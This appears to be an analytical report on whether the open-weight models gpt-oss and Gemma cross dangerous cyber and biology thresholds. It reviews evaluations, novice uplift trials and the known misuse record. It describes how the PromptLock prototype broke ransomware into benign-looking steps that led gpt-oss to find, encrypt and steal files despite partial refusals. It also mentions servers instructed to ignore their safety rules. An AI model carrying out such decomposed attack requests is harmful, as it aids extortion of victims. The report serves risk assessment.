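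Larger open models have also improved with better tools. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo compared five of them with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on versions of a well-known software bug. With Claude Code as the scaffold, most did significantly worse than Opus, but a scaffold designed for the task closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout, even though it has the same base model as the weaker GLM-5. Iozzo concluded that post-training, the training a model receives after learning from its main body of text, matters more than architecture.

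Iozzo's result raises some doubt about OpenAI's worst-case test. If better post-training alone can take an open model from well behind Opus to matching it, training on a larger or better-chosen set of exercises than OpenAI's 264 CTF challenges might have improved gpt-oss more. But Z.ai may have spent far more on GLM-5.1 than an attacker could afford, and finding one bug is a much narrower task than running an attack.

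Repeated attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents per task on tasks it always solved, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts for a 75% chance of solving a professional CTF challenge. If gpt-oss cost as little to run as DeepSeek V4 Pro, those attempts would cost about $100, which most attackers could afford.

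Nobody appears to have published a serious attempt to raise the hacking ability of gpt-oss or Gemma with the tools of 2026. McGrath thought models like Gemma 4 could do well with fine-tuning and a better scaffold, but he didn't try either. AISI made no special effort to draw out the full ability of the open models it tested, and it expected its results to slightly understate what they can do.

The experiment would be fairly easy to run, since both models are free to download and AISI already has a suitable cyber range. It would show whether gpt-oss scored zero on OpenAI's ranges because of the model itself or because of the tools it had in 2025. A gain as large as the one Probst and colleagues found would not by itself bring gpt-oss to the High threshold, because automating a whole attack is much harder than privilege escalation.

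## What have outside tests found about help with biological weapons?

A hacking test can come close to the real harm because testers can see whether a model gets through a simulated network. Biology has no safe equivalent, since testers can't ask people to make a dangerous pathogen and count how many succeed.

OpenAI's biology threshold depends on how much a model helps novices. Testing that directly would take two groups of novices, one with the model and one without, working in a laboratory for several months with a harmless substitute for the pathogen. Almost all published tests leave out the novices and instead score the model's own answers to exam questions.

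Models do very well on these exams, but it is hard to know what their scores mean. METR (2026) published a post by a researcher who had helped run one of the few trials with real beginners. He recalled that in early 2025, despite o3's high scores, it was still unclear whether such a model could help novices do laboratory work they could not do without it.

### One outside test of gpt-oss

Only one outside developer, Reflection AI, appears to have published biology results that include gpt-oss. It released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026 and compared it with twelve other open models, including the standard gpt-oss-120b. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers several tests written by SecureBio, which had also tested gpt-oss before its release.

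The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 questions about practical laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. A model gets a point only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one. All 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, while biologists who answered questions in their own specialities had a median score below 31%. On a broader test of 200 questions about routine molecular biology, every model scored at least 43.2%, while the experts' median was below 33%. So gpt-oss-120b, like the other models, beat the median expert by at least ten percentage points on both tests.

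The gap may be larger for an uncensored copy, because Reflection AI tested the model as released and counted refusals as wrong answers. The result is consistent with OpenAI's own tests, which had already shown gpt-oss ahead of experts on several kinds of written question. All 13 models passed the same bar, so the result does little to distinguish between them. Reflection AI cautions that the molecular biology scores don't establish whether a model would improve anyone's experiments.

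Reflection AI also had a reason to welcome high scores for its rivals, because it judged Beam by the risk it added to a baseline that included gpt-oss. Beam came first on the pathogen test, but only one point separated the top five models, so by this measure it added no material risk. OpenAI had made a similar argument about gpt-oss fifteen months earlier.

Nobody appears to have published a study that fine-tuned gpt-oss or Gemma on biology after release. OpenAI's own malicious fine-tuning is still the only measurement of how much such training can increase gpt-oss's biology capabilities, and Gemma has no comparable measurement.

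### An eight-week trial in a laboratory

The best evidence about beginners comes from a trial of hosted models, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. Earlier laboratory studies had ten or fewer participants or were short.

Active Site, the research organisation that ran the trial, recruited 153 people around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours each weekday, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff who assessed their samples did not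 know who had used a model.

Participants had five tasks, which together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure liquids accurately, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. They could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

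The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | Language models and internet | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, counting only people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

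Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

The result for the core tasks is too uncertain to support a firm conclusion by itself. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter of what it was without them or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

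After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also had higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The most plausible reading is a modest benefit, and a very large one looks unlikely, at least for beginners working under these conditions with these models.

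Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) had forecast higher figures, 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with models. Between the second week and the eighth, participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that the models were helping. Both groups rated YouTube above any single model.

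### Was it the hands or the advice?

A popular explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people gain by doing a procedure or watching someone do it. If that is the real barrier, a text-only model can't help much, however well it scores on exams. That would be reassuring about gpt-oss, because later improvements in prompting or software wouldn't let it show a beginner how to hold a pipette.

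The explanation has two problems. First, more than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells, a task Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Second, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (SecureBio, October 2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity specialists risk relying too much on inexperience as a defence.

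The models also often gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalyzed the trial that SecureBio and RAND, a policy research institute, carried out in 2026. They looked at the DNA assembly task, which starts with choosing DNA fragments and a method, a step people can do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to finish, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

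The participants' notebooks, however, showed that many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, roughly double the 21% implied by the original count. The 41% may be somewhat high for the group as a whole, because people who chose well may also have been more careful in the lab. Even so, a good part of the failure happened before inexperience in the lab could matter.

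Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. A repeat of the trial with current models might therefore find a larger benefit.

The reanalysis has mixed implications for gpt-oss. The model's weights date from the same summer as the trial, so it doesn't benefit from later improvements in hosted models. But choosing fragments is a computing problem that software can help with, and Hong and colleagues mention newer systems specialised for biology that make far fewer errors in sequence analysis. If bad advice was what held people back, somebody could improve the advice from gpt-oss by connecting it to better tools, without changing its weights. It would be much harder to make up for poor lab technique, if that was the obstacle.

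### Large gains on a computer, none in written plans

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Its participants, who had little biology experience, worked through eight sets of questions and computer exercises, several of them from SecureBio. Some used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and others used the internet alone. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

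Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, a little more than threefold. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the group with models scored 41.3%, the group without them scored 10.4%, and experts scored 31.0%. Almost 90% of the people with models gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards.

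The study was small. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, with access to models for some tasks and not for others. Another 47 with a technical background did the programming tasks, usually one each. The ten also don't closely match OpenAI's definition of a novice, which assumes a basic relevant technical background.

More importantly, the models could answer many of these questions by themselves. On the pathogen test, they averaged 41.1% alone, almost exactly what people scored with their help. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% alone, while people using them scored only 25.3%. People can raise their scores by copying a model's answers without understanding them. So the study mostly confirms that beginners can get information from the models, which is useful but falls well short of showing that they can act on it.

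One exercise supports this reading. When the researchers gave everyone a published paper that set out the method, having a model no longer gave people an advantage. People without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%. The researchers attribute this to the paper, although they also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants. A model may help most when the alternative is a long search, and less when people already have the key document.

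Amazon tested planning, which falls between answering questions and laboratory work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 139 biology participants had each taken at least one college course in a relevant life science but had not completed a degree in it, which is close to OpenAI's idea of a novice. Some had only a search engine, some had an unreleased frontier model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

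The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Uplift for biological plans did not meet this standard, and experts gave those plans, on average, about a 7% chance of ending in a successful release. The standard is demanding, so smaller gains could have gone uncounted. But the same method found material uplift in the radiological plans, with slightly fewer people, which suggests that it could detect a real effect.

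Nobody tried to carry out any of the plans, so the ratings are expert guesses. Gupta and colleagues tried to balance the groups by participants' experience with language models, but they don't describe the assignment as random.

By contrast, Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic had found notable uplift in its own trials of planning how to acquire a bioweapon, and that this contributed to the stricter safeguards on Opus 4. They add that earlier uplift studies were very small, with perhaps eight to ten people.

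*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against putting numbers like these, 1.4 for the laboratory and 4.2 for the computer, on one scale, because the studies range from written questions to hands-on work and measure different things. The findings are compatible if models are much better at supplying information than at helping a beginner complete eight weeks of experiments. The laboratory evidence matters most for OpenAI's threshold, because the threshold is about creating a threat and a correct answer is only part of that.

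### From the trials to gpt-oss

None of these studies gave novices gpt-oss, so any conclusion about gpt-oss has to be inferred from results with the models they did use.

1. Hosted models from mid-2025, including o3, gave beginners at most modest help in the laboratory.
2. The version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI had fine-tuned for harm was about as good at biology as o3, and worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols.
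3. That version would therefore have helped the same beginners no more than the hosted models did.
4. Help on that scale is less than OpenAI means by High capability, so gpt-oss was below the threshold.

If the argument holds, it strengthens a weak part of OpenAI's case, which relied on the company's own judgement that o3 was below the High threshold. The laboratory trial is the first sizeable independent evidence on whether that judgement was right, and it favours OpenAI. If people with models had finished the core tasks several times as often as people without them, the claim about o3 would have been hard to defend, and so would the claim about gpt-oss, which depends on it.

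The comparison also favors gpt-oss's critics in some ways, because the AI group had more help than gpt-oss alone could give. They had models from three companies and could check one against another. Late in the trial they had GPT-5, whose reasoning version OpenAI was treating as High as a precaution. 60% of them also sent the models photographs of their work, whereas gpt-oss only handles text. The comparison group had the internet but no AI, which made it a reasonable stand-in for the 2021 tools that OpenAI uses as its baseline.

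The weakest step is probably the second, in which OpenAI used benchmarks to rank gpt-oss against o3. The trial's main lesson is that benchmarks are a poor guide to what happens in a laboratory. Two models with the same exam score might handle a beginner's confused question very differently. Rodriguez and colleagues found that this kind of robustness varied between generations of models, and nobody seems to have measured it for gpt-oss. More generally, it is still unclear how well benchmark scores track real ability in the laboratory. A team at the University of Virginia has a grant to study this, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

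Outside testing gives some support to the ranking, at least. The standard gpt-oss-120b scored 48.3% or more on Reflection AI's run of the pathogen test, and the models in the study by Zhang and colleagues averaged 41.1%. Reflection AI used a newer release of the test, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that gpt-oss is in the same class as the models the novices used, as OpenAI said, and isn't obviously weaker.

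Another gap is that participants in the laboratory trial used ordinary models, with no fine-tuning and no software built for the task. A determined attacker could add both to gpt-oss. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", a phrase from Wallace and colleagues' paper on gpt-oss. OpenAI did test a fine-tuned version, but only with written questions, so no study covers both a worst-case model and real beginners.

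The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and ingredients, which an attacker would have to obtain, possibly with a model's help. The tasks were simplified, and participants never had to combine them into one project. But participants had to work alone and stop after eight weeks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that lone actors mostly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool their skills and turn the same information into something they can use. A trial of individuals could miss what groups can do with that information.

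The last step depends on how much uplift counts as meaningful help with a weapon, and OpenAI has never given a number. Most people probably wouldn't count a model that makes success 1.4 times as likely. At 2.6 times, the top of the range, it is less clear. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Based on the pooled estimate from 2025, a fivefold effect on a typical task is very unlikely.

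Together, the trials moderately support OpenAI's claim. They make it less likely that a model of gpt-oss's ability turned beginners into competent virologists in 2025. They are much less informative about gpt-oss with the tools of late 2026, because those tools could correct some of the mistakes that slowed people down.

### Why the argument is weaker for Gemma 4

The same reasoning is fairly safe for the older Gemma models. Google described the largest Gemma 3 as comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the laboratory trial used the much stronger Gemini 2.5. If Gemini 2.5 and its rivals gave beginners only modest help, Gemma 3 would presumably have given less.

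Gemma 4 came out more than seven months after the trial ended, and neither Google nor anyone else has published a biology test that shows whether it is more or less capable than the models in the trial. The only available evidence is general science scores. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, found that the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 answered 85.7% of the GPQA science questions correctly, compared with 76.2% for gpt-oss-120b.

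GPQA tests graduate-level science, much of it physics and chemistry, rather than dangerous knowledge. A model can do well on it without knowing the obscure facts that help on virology tests, and Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, has less room for such facts than gpt-oss-120b, with 117 billion. Still, Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. If that pattern holds for Gemma 4, it may well match gpt-oss-120b on the tests where gpt-oss beats the experts. Gemma 4 can also take images as input, such as photographs of failed experiments, which gpt-oss cannot.

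Google last published an assessment of Gemma's knowledge of weapons for Gemma 3, and rated it "low". The largest Gemma 3 model scored about half as high on GPQA as Gemma 4, so that rating is very weak evidence about the model people are now downloading. A new assessment would take little work, since the pathogen test has only 100 questions and Reflection AI ran it three times on each of 13 models.

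## Has either model been tied to serious misuse?

A search of threat reports and incident records up to early December 2026 found nobody using gpt-oss or Gemma to cause harm on the scale that the thresholds describe. It also found no ordinary crime, such as theft or extortion, in which investigators named either model as the tool. The most alarming case involving gpt-oss turned out to be a university experiment, and the best-known dispute about Gemma concerned false statements about a politician.

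The remaining cases are a demonstration and a kind of harm that the thresholds don't cover. Investigators have named other models, both open and hosted, in real attacks.

### PromptLock

On 27 August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI published gpt-oss, the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files, and often copies them too, so that criminals can demand payment. ESET's researchers had found Windows and Linux versions of PromptLock on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files to check them against antivirus programs.

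PromptLock contained written instructions where ordinary ransomware contains the code for each step of the attack. It sent these instructions to gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own hardware. The model returned short scripts, which PromptLock ran to search the computer, copy files and encrypt them. A function for destroying files was inactive.

ESET's press release called the discovery of PromptLock a potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate. But ESET had not seen the program used in an actual attack, and it believed from the start that PromptLock was a proof of concept or unfinished. One clue was that the Bitcoin address in the program's instructions reportedly belonged to Bitcoin's anonymous creator, so a ransom sent there would not have reached the attacker.

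Researchers at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering then confirmed that they had written it. In CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, Md Raz, a doctoral student and lead author of the team's paper, said the team had uploaded the program to VirusTotal during final testing. ESET found it there without knowing where it came from. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET discovered the origin two days after the announcement. ESET added a correction to its article on 3 September, but stood by its description of PromptLock as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

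That description is defensible, since a prototype can be the first of its kind. But it made the case sound worse than it was, and people who saw only the first headlines could easily think that criminals had used gpt-oss in a ransomware attack. *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, classes PromptLock as a hazard because it could lead to harm but had not caused any.

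The program would not have worked well as a weapon either. According to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, it does not function outside a laboratory. SecurityWeek noted that an attack would require several conditions that are unlikely on typical networks, including access to Ollama. The Ollama requirement isn't fundamental, though, because in the researchers' tests the model ran on a different machine from the one under attack.

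### What gpt-oss contributed

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) tested both sizes of gpt-oss on a Windows computer, a company server and a small device standing in for an industrial controller. Each machine held 200 to 500 files, including ten sensitive ones that the researchers had planted. In each attack, the model had to list the files, pick out the sensitive ones, read them, decide whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, write the code to do so, and write a ransom note. The researchers ran the attack ten times on each machine with each model.

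| Result | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Files on the machine that it found | 98% | 98% |
| Sensitive files that it identified | 63% | 69% |
| Runs in which it extracted the contents of sensitive files | 28 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Chosen files that it then stole, encrypted or destroyed | 90% | 96% |
| Working encryption code that matched the published standard | 1 of 8 | All |

Both models almost always chose the kind of attack that the researchers considered right for the machine and wrote a usable ransom note every time.

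The smaller model, the one in the samples ESET found, was poor at encryption. Most of its errors were small enough that an attacker could allow for them when unlocking the files. In rare cases the encryption would have been weak, or the files would have been lost for good. Losing the files would also hurt a criminal whose business depends on returning them. Raz and colleagues concluded that the encryption step needs a larger model such as gpt-oss-120b.

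The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored low on extracting contents because it often refused to write code that would read out private data. The attack continued anyway. In one run, the model refused that step and then encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files, so the refusal only made the ransom note less personal. The researchers used no jailbreak. Each request looked like ordinary programming work by itself, and the model never received the whole plan.

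The researchers themselves wrote the program that ran the steps in order, the instructions for each step, an outline of the encryption routine and a backup method for copying files out. They also assumed that the attacker already had access to the victim's computer. The prototype did not break in, gain extra privileges, spread to other machines or try to evade security software.

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold is mostly about those missing parts. PromptLock is consistent with gpt-oss's scores of zero on OpenAI's cyber ranges. Writing a script that encrypts a list of files is a routine programming task, and a model that can't break into a network can still do it well.

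Raz and colleagues make a stronger case about ordinary crime. One complete run used about 23,000 tokens, the fragments of text a model processes, which would cost less than a dollar even from a hosted model. They argue that criminals who no longer need skilled staff could profitably attack victims who are now too small to be worth attacking. The code also differed on every run, making it harder for antivirus programs to recognise, and the attack left little of the usual trace because it touched so few files. Raz told CyberScoop that none of the major antivirus products had detected the program.

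The saving is smaller than it looks, though, because the experiment left out the break-in, which takes much of an attacker's skill. Criminals can also already rent finished ransomware from groups that take a share of the profits, as the paper describes. The researchers designed their program to work with any language model, so without gpt-oss they could have used another open model that writes code about as well.

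### The models that attackers did use

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* listed five pieces of malware that had used AI in new ways that year. It marked PromptLock as experimental and three of the others as seen in real operations.

One of those three, PROMPTSTEAL, relied on an open-weight model. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine in June 2025. The software prompted Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba coding model, to write Windows commands that would gather information about the computer and copy documents. It then ran the commands and sent the results to the attackers. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations.

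APT28's use of Qwen is closer to the worry about open models than PromptLock is, because a government's hackers actually carried it out. Still, they probably chose Qwen for convenience, since the commands were simple and gpt-oss-20b wrote more complicated scripts in the NYU experiment. APT28 could not have used gpt-oss in June 2025, because OpenAI released it in August. It could have used Gemma 3, which had been out for about three months.

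PROMPTSTEAL also sent its requests to an online service, Hugging Face's, instead of running its own copy of Qwen. It probably used stolen access credentials, and Hugging Face could in principle have blocked the requests. In *AI-powered malware is here* (Axios, 2025), Billy Leonard, a technical lead in Google's group, said his team was closely watching the software's reliance on an open model.

Most of the other named cases involve hosted models. According to the CyberScoop article, Anthropic reported in August 2025, the month PromptLock was announced, that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included health care providers and emergency services. The criminal used Claude Code to help break into networks and decide which data to take. A hosted model with a safety team behind it had thus been used in real extortion while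 PromptLock, the open-weight version, was still a laboratory exercise.

Google's next report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), mentions neither gpt-oss nor Gemma. It describes state-backed hackers from China, Iran and North Korea using Gemini for tasks such as researching targets, writing phishing messages and fixing code. According to the report, criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on mature ones. Its example is Xanthorox, a toolkit that its sellers advertised as a private, self-hosted AI for writing malware and phishing messages. Google found that it ran on commercial products, including Gemini.

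| Case | Model named | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, open-weight | Russian state hackers used it against Ukraine |
| Data theft and extortion, August 2025 | Claude, hosted | A criminal attacked at least 17 organisations |
| Xanthorox | Gemini and other commercial models, hosted | Sellers offered it to criminals |
| PROMPTFLUX, which rewrites its own code | Gemini, hosted | Still in development or testing |
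| HONESTCUE, which fetches other malware | Gemini, hosted | Probably a proof of concept |
| PromptLock | gpt-oss-20b, open-weight | University prototype |

Xanthorox is the most interesting case for the debate about open weights because its makers relied on hosted models, even though its buyers wanted a model that no company was monitoring. Anyone can run gpt-oss and Gemma that way for free, whereas the hosted services could shut the makers out, and Google did disable their accounts. Perhaps the hosted models were better or easier to set up. The choice suggests that these sellers didn't put much value on freedom from monitoring in 2025, although buyers plainly thought they were paying for it.

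Gemini features more heavily in the table partly because Google can see how people use Gemini but not how they use copies of Gemma on their own computers. Google said in February 2026 that no state-backed group had made a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat, but its findings have since become more serious.

On 11 May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described a shift towards industrial-scale use of generative models in attacks. A Fortune article that beSpacific quotes in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that hackers had used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day as part of a plan to attack many targets. Google believed it might have stopped the operation, and did not think the hackers had used Gemini. That leaves many possible models, including gpt-oss and Gemma, but is not evidence that either was used.

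A further Google report, published on 8 September, described criminals and state-backed groups using AI to automate and enlarge their attacks (Townsend 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). By the time of Google's 16 November report, attackers were using systems of several cooperating AI agents to speed up multi-stage intrusions (Arghire 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*).

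OpenAI wrote its High threshold in cybersecurity to catch this kind of automation, so it matters which models these attackers used. Anyone building such a system in the second half of 2026 could download GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, which did far better in government hacking tests than gpt-oss had a year earlier. If any of the attackers' models were open-weight, gpt-oss and Gemma are therefore not the obvious guesses.

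### Servers that anyone can use

An attacker can use an open model running on someone else's computer. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on, but its owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 Ollama servers open to the internet in 130 countries over 293 days.

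These surveys give the best available picture of which open models people run. SentinelLABS ranked Llama first, Qwen2 second and Gemma 2 third, whether it counted servers, sightings or days online. gpt-oss was not in the top three. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, so even gpt-oss-20b is larger than what many of these server owners run.

Gemma's third place shows that it is popular and easy to reach, not that anyone misuses it. SentinelLABS explains how criminals could use the servers to produce spam, phishing messages or disinformation at the owner's expense, or to hide behind a household's internet address, but it documents no attack. Nearly half of the servers could call external tools, which makes them more useful to an intruder than servers that only produce text.

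The most direct sign of intent is that at least 201 servers, about one in 870, had standing instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. SentinelLABS regards this figure as a minimum because it could see only the instructions that servers revealed. The count would also miss uncensored derivatives, which need no such instruction. Many people want an unrestricted model for fiction, security work or curiosity, so the count is weak evidence of crime. SentinelLABS did not break it down by model family.

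The total of 175,108 is also higher than the number of servers an attacker could find at any one time. More than a third appeared only once during the 293 days, and about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. *Ollama Drama*, a separate Censys study, found about 10,600 exposed servers, of which 1,500 answered at least one of two test questions.

ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, describes two campaigns against AI systems in *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems*. In one, attackers tried to make AI servers connect to machines that the attackers controlled. In the other, they sent trivial questions, such as how many states there are in the United States, to more than 73 AI services to find out which models were behind them, including Claude, Llama, Grok and DeepSeek. ThaiCERT treats this as an early warning. The attackers were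 mapping what was available, and the account doesn't connect them with a later crime or with either gpt-oss or Gemma.

### Google's statement about Gemma, and a different kind of harm

Google said in 2025 that it had not yet received any reports of malicious use of Gemma. This agrees with the rest of the record, but it is weaker than it sounds, because Google would have to rely on someone else to notice the misuse, recognise the model and report it. Google's February 2026 threat report neither repeats nor withdraws the statement.

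The dispute that brought Gemma to public attention in 2025 involved no malicious user. At a US Senate commerce committee hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, questioned a Google representative about news articles Gemma had invented that falsely linked her and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to child abuse. She then found that Gemma also produced links to fake articles when asked about her, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025). The OECD's *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (2025) describes the output as false and defamatory allegations of sexual misconduct.

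Google responded by removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers to try out models. In a statement dated 1 November 2025, reproduced in Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*, Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, which it had never intended. On 21 November Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, complaining that the company had not meaningfully answered her concerns.

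Gemma made up accusations, which can seriously harm the people accused but have no bearing on Google's Critical Capability Levels for weapons or cyberattacks. If anything, a tendency to make things up would make a model a worse guide to a difficult laboratory procedure, where a confident wrong answer can waste weeks of work.

Google's response is more relevant, because it shows what the company can still do after a release. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported on 3 November that developers could still reach Gemma through Google's API. The weights also stayed public. Anyone who had downloaded them could keep asking the same question about the senator, and Google could not correct the answer.

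### What the search covered

None of the sources checked identifies gpt-oss or Gemma as a tool in a real attack or describes severe harm from either model. The search ran to early December 2026 and covered Google's list of AI-enabled malware (5 November 2025) and its threat report (12 February 2026), research by ESET and NYU on PromptLock, the SentinelLABS and Censys surveys of exposed servers, and the OECD's entries on PromptLock (2 September 2025) and Gemma (31 October 2025).

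For Google's reports of 11 May, 8 September and 16 November 2026, the search covered only the main findings. It did not cover OpenAI's or Microsoft's threat reports or the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Any of these sources could describe a crime involving gpt-oss or Gemma that the search missed.

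## What can the absence of a catastrophe prove?

No public record found so far links gpt-oss or Gemma to severe harm, and by early December 2026 gpt-oss had been publicly available for sixteen months. This supports the claims that the models are below dangerous capability thresholds only to the extent that a model above them would have made a catastrophe likely in that time. The evidence is weak if sixteen months without a catastrophe would have been almost as likely with a model above the thresholds as with one below them.

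### How far a quiet record should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, measures the effect. Let *p* be the probability that someone gave to a below-threshold claim before looking at the record. Let *a* be the chance of a quiet record if the claim is true, and *b* the chance of one if it is false. After a quiet period, the probability becomes:

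p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone is 80% confident in OpenAI's claim and thinks sixteen months without a catastrophe would be 99% likely if the claim is true and 90% likely if it is false. The formula gives 0.792 / (0.792 + 0.180), or about 81.5%, so the sixteen months raise that person's confidence by about 1.5 percentage points.

For biology, even that is probably too generous. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the chance that a lone attacker, or a group of up to five, causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. Its central estimate is 0.15% a year without further AI progress. That rises to 1.0% a year if AI enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them write a satisfactory attack plan. At these rates,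 the chance of no such epidemic over sixteen months is 99.8% in the safer case and 98.7% in the more dangerous one. Sixteen months without one would therefore raise the 80% estimate only to 80.2%.

A separate survey leads to almost the same result. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median rose to 1.5% if models gained several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. With those figures, the 80% becomes 80.3%.

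Neither set of figures is about gpt-oss, and Righetti's thresholds are more specific than OpenAI's definition of High. Righetti's 90% range for the dangerous case is also very wide, reaching about 13% a year. Even at 13%, there would be about an 83% chance of sixteen months passing without a catastrophe, so the estimate would rise only from 80% to 83%.

On Righetti's central figures, it would take about 180 years without an epidemic of this kind to raise 80% to 95%, whereas a single such epidemic would lower it to below 40%. Righetti also notes, as the scientific advisory group JASON did in 2009, that checking forecasts of rare events against the past gives little information about how good the forecasts are.

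The starting estimate therefore matters much more than the record. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, a post on LessWrong, put the chance that a fully elicited o3 was above the company's biology threshold at perhaps 35%. Applying that estimate to gpt-oss would give a 65% chance that it was below the threshold, and the invented likelihoods above would raise that to 67%.

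### The rate that silence cannot exclude

Another question is how often a harmful event could be happening without anyone having seen one yet. Medical researchers face this problem when a drug trial finds no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the "rule of three": if none of *n* patients has the side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. After 300 patients without a problem, the true risk could still be 1 in 100. The article also advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

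For events spread over time, the equivalent formula is:

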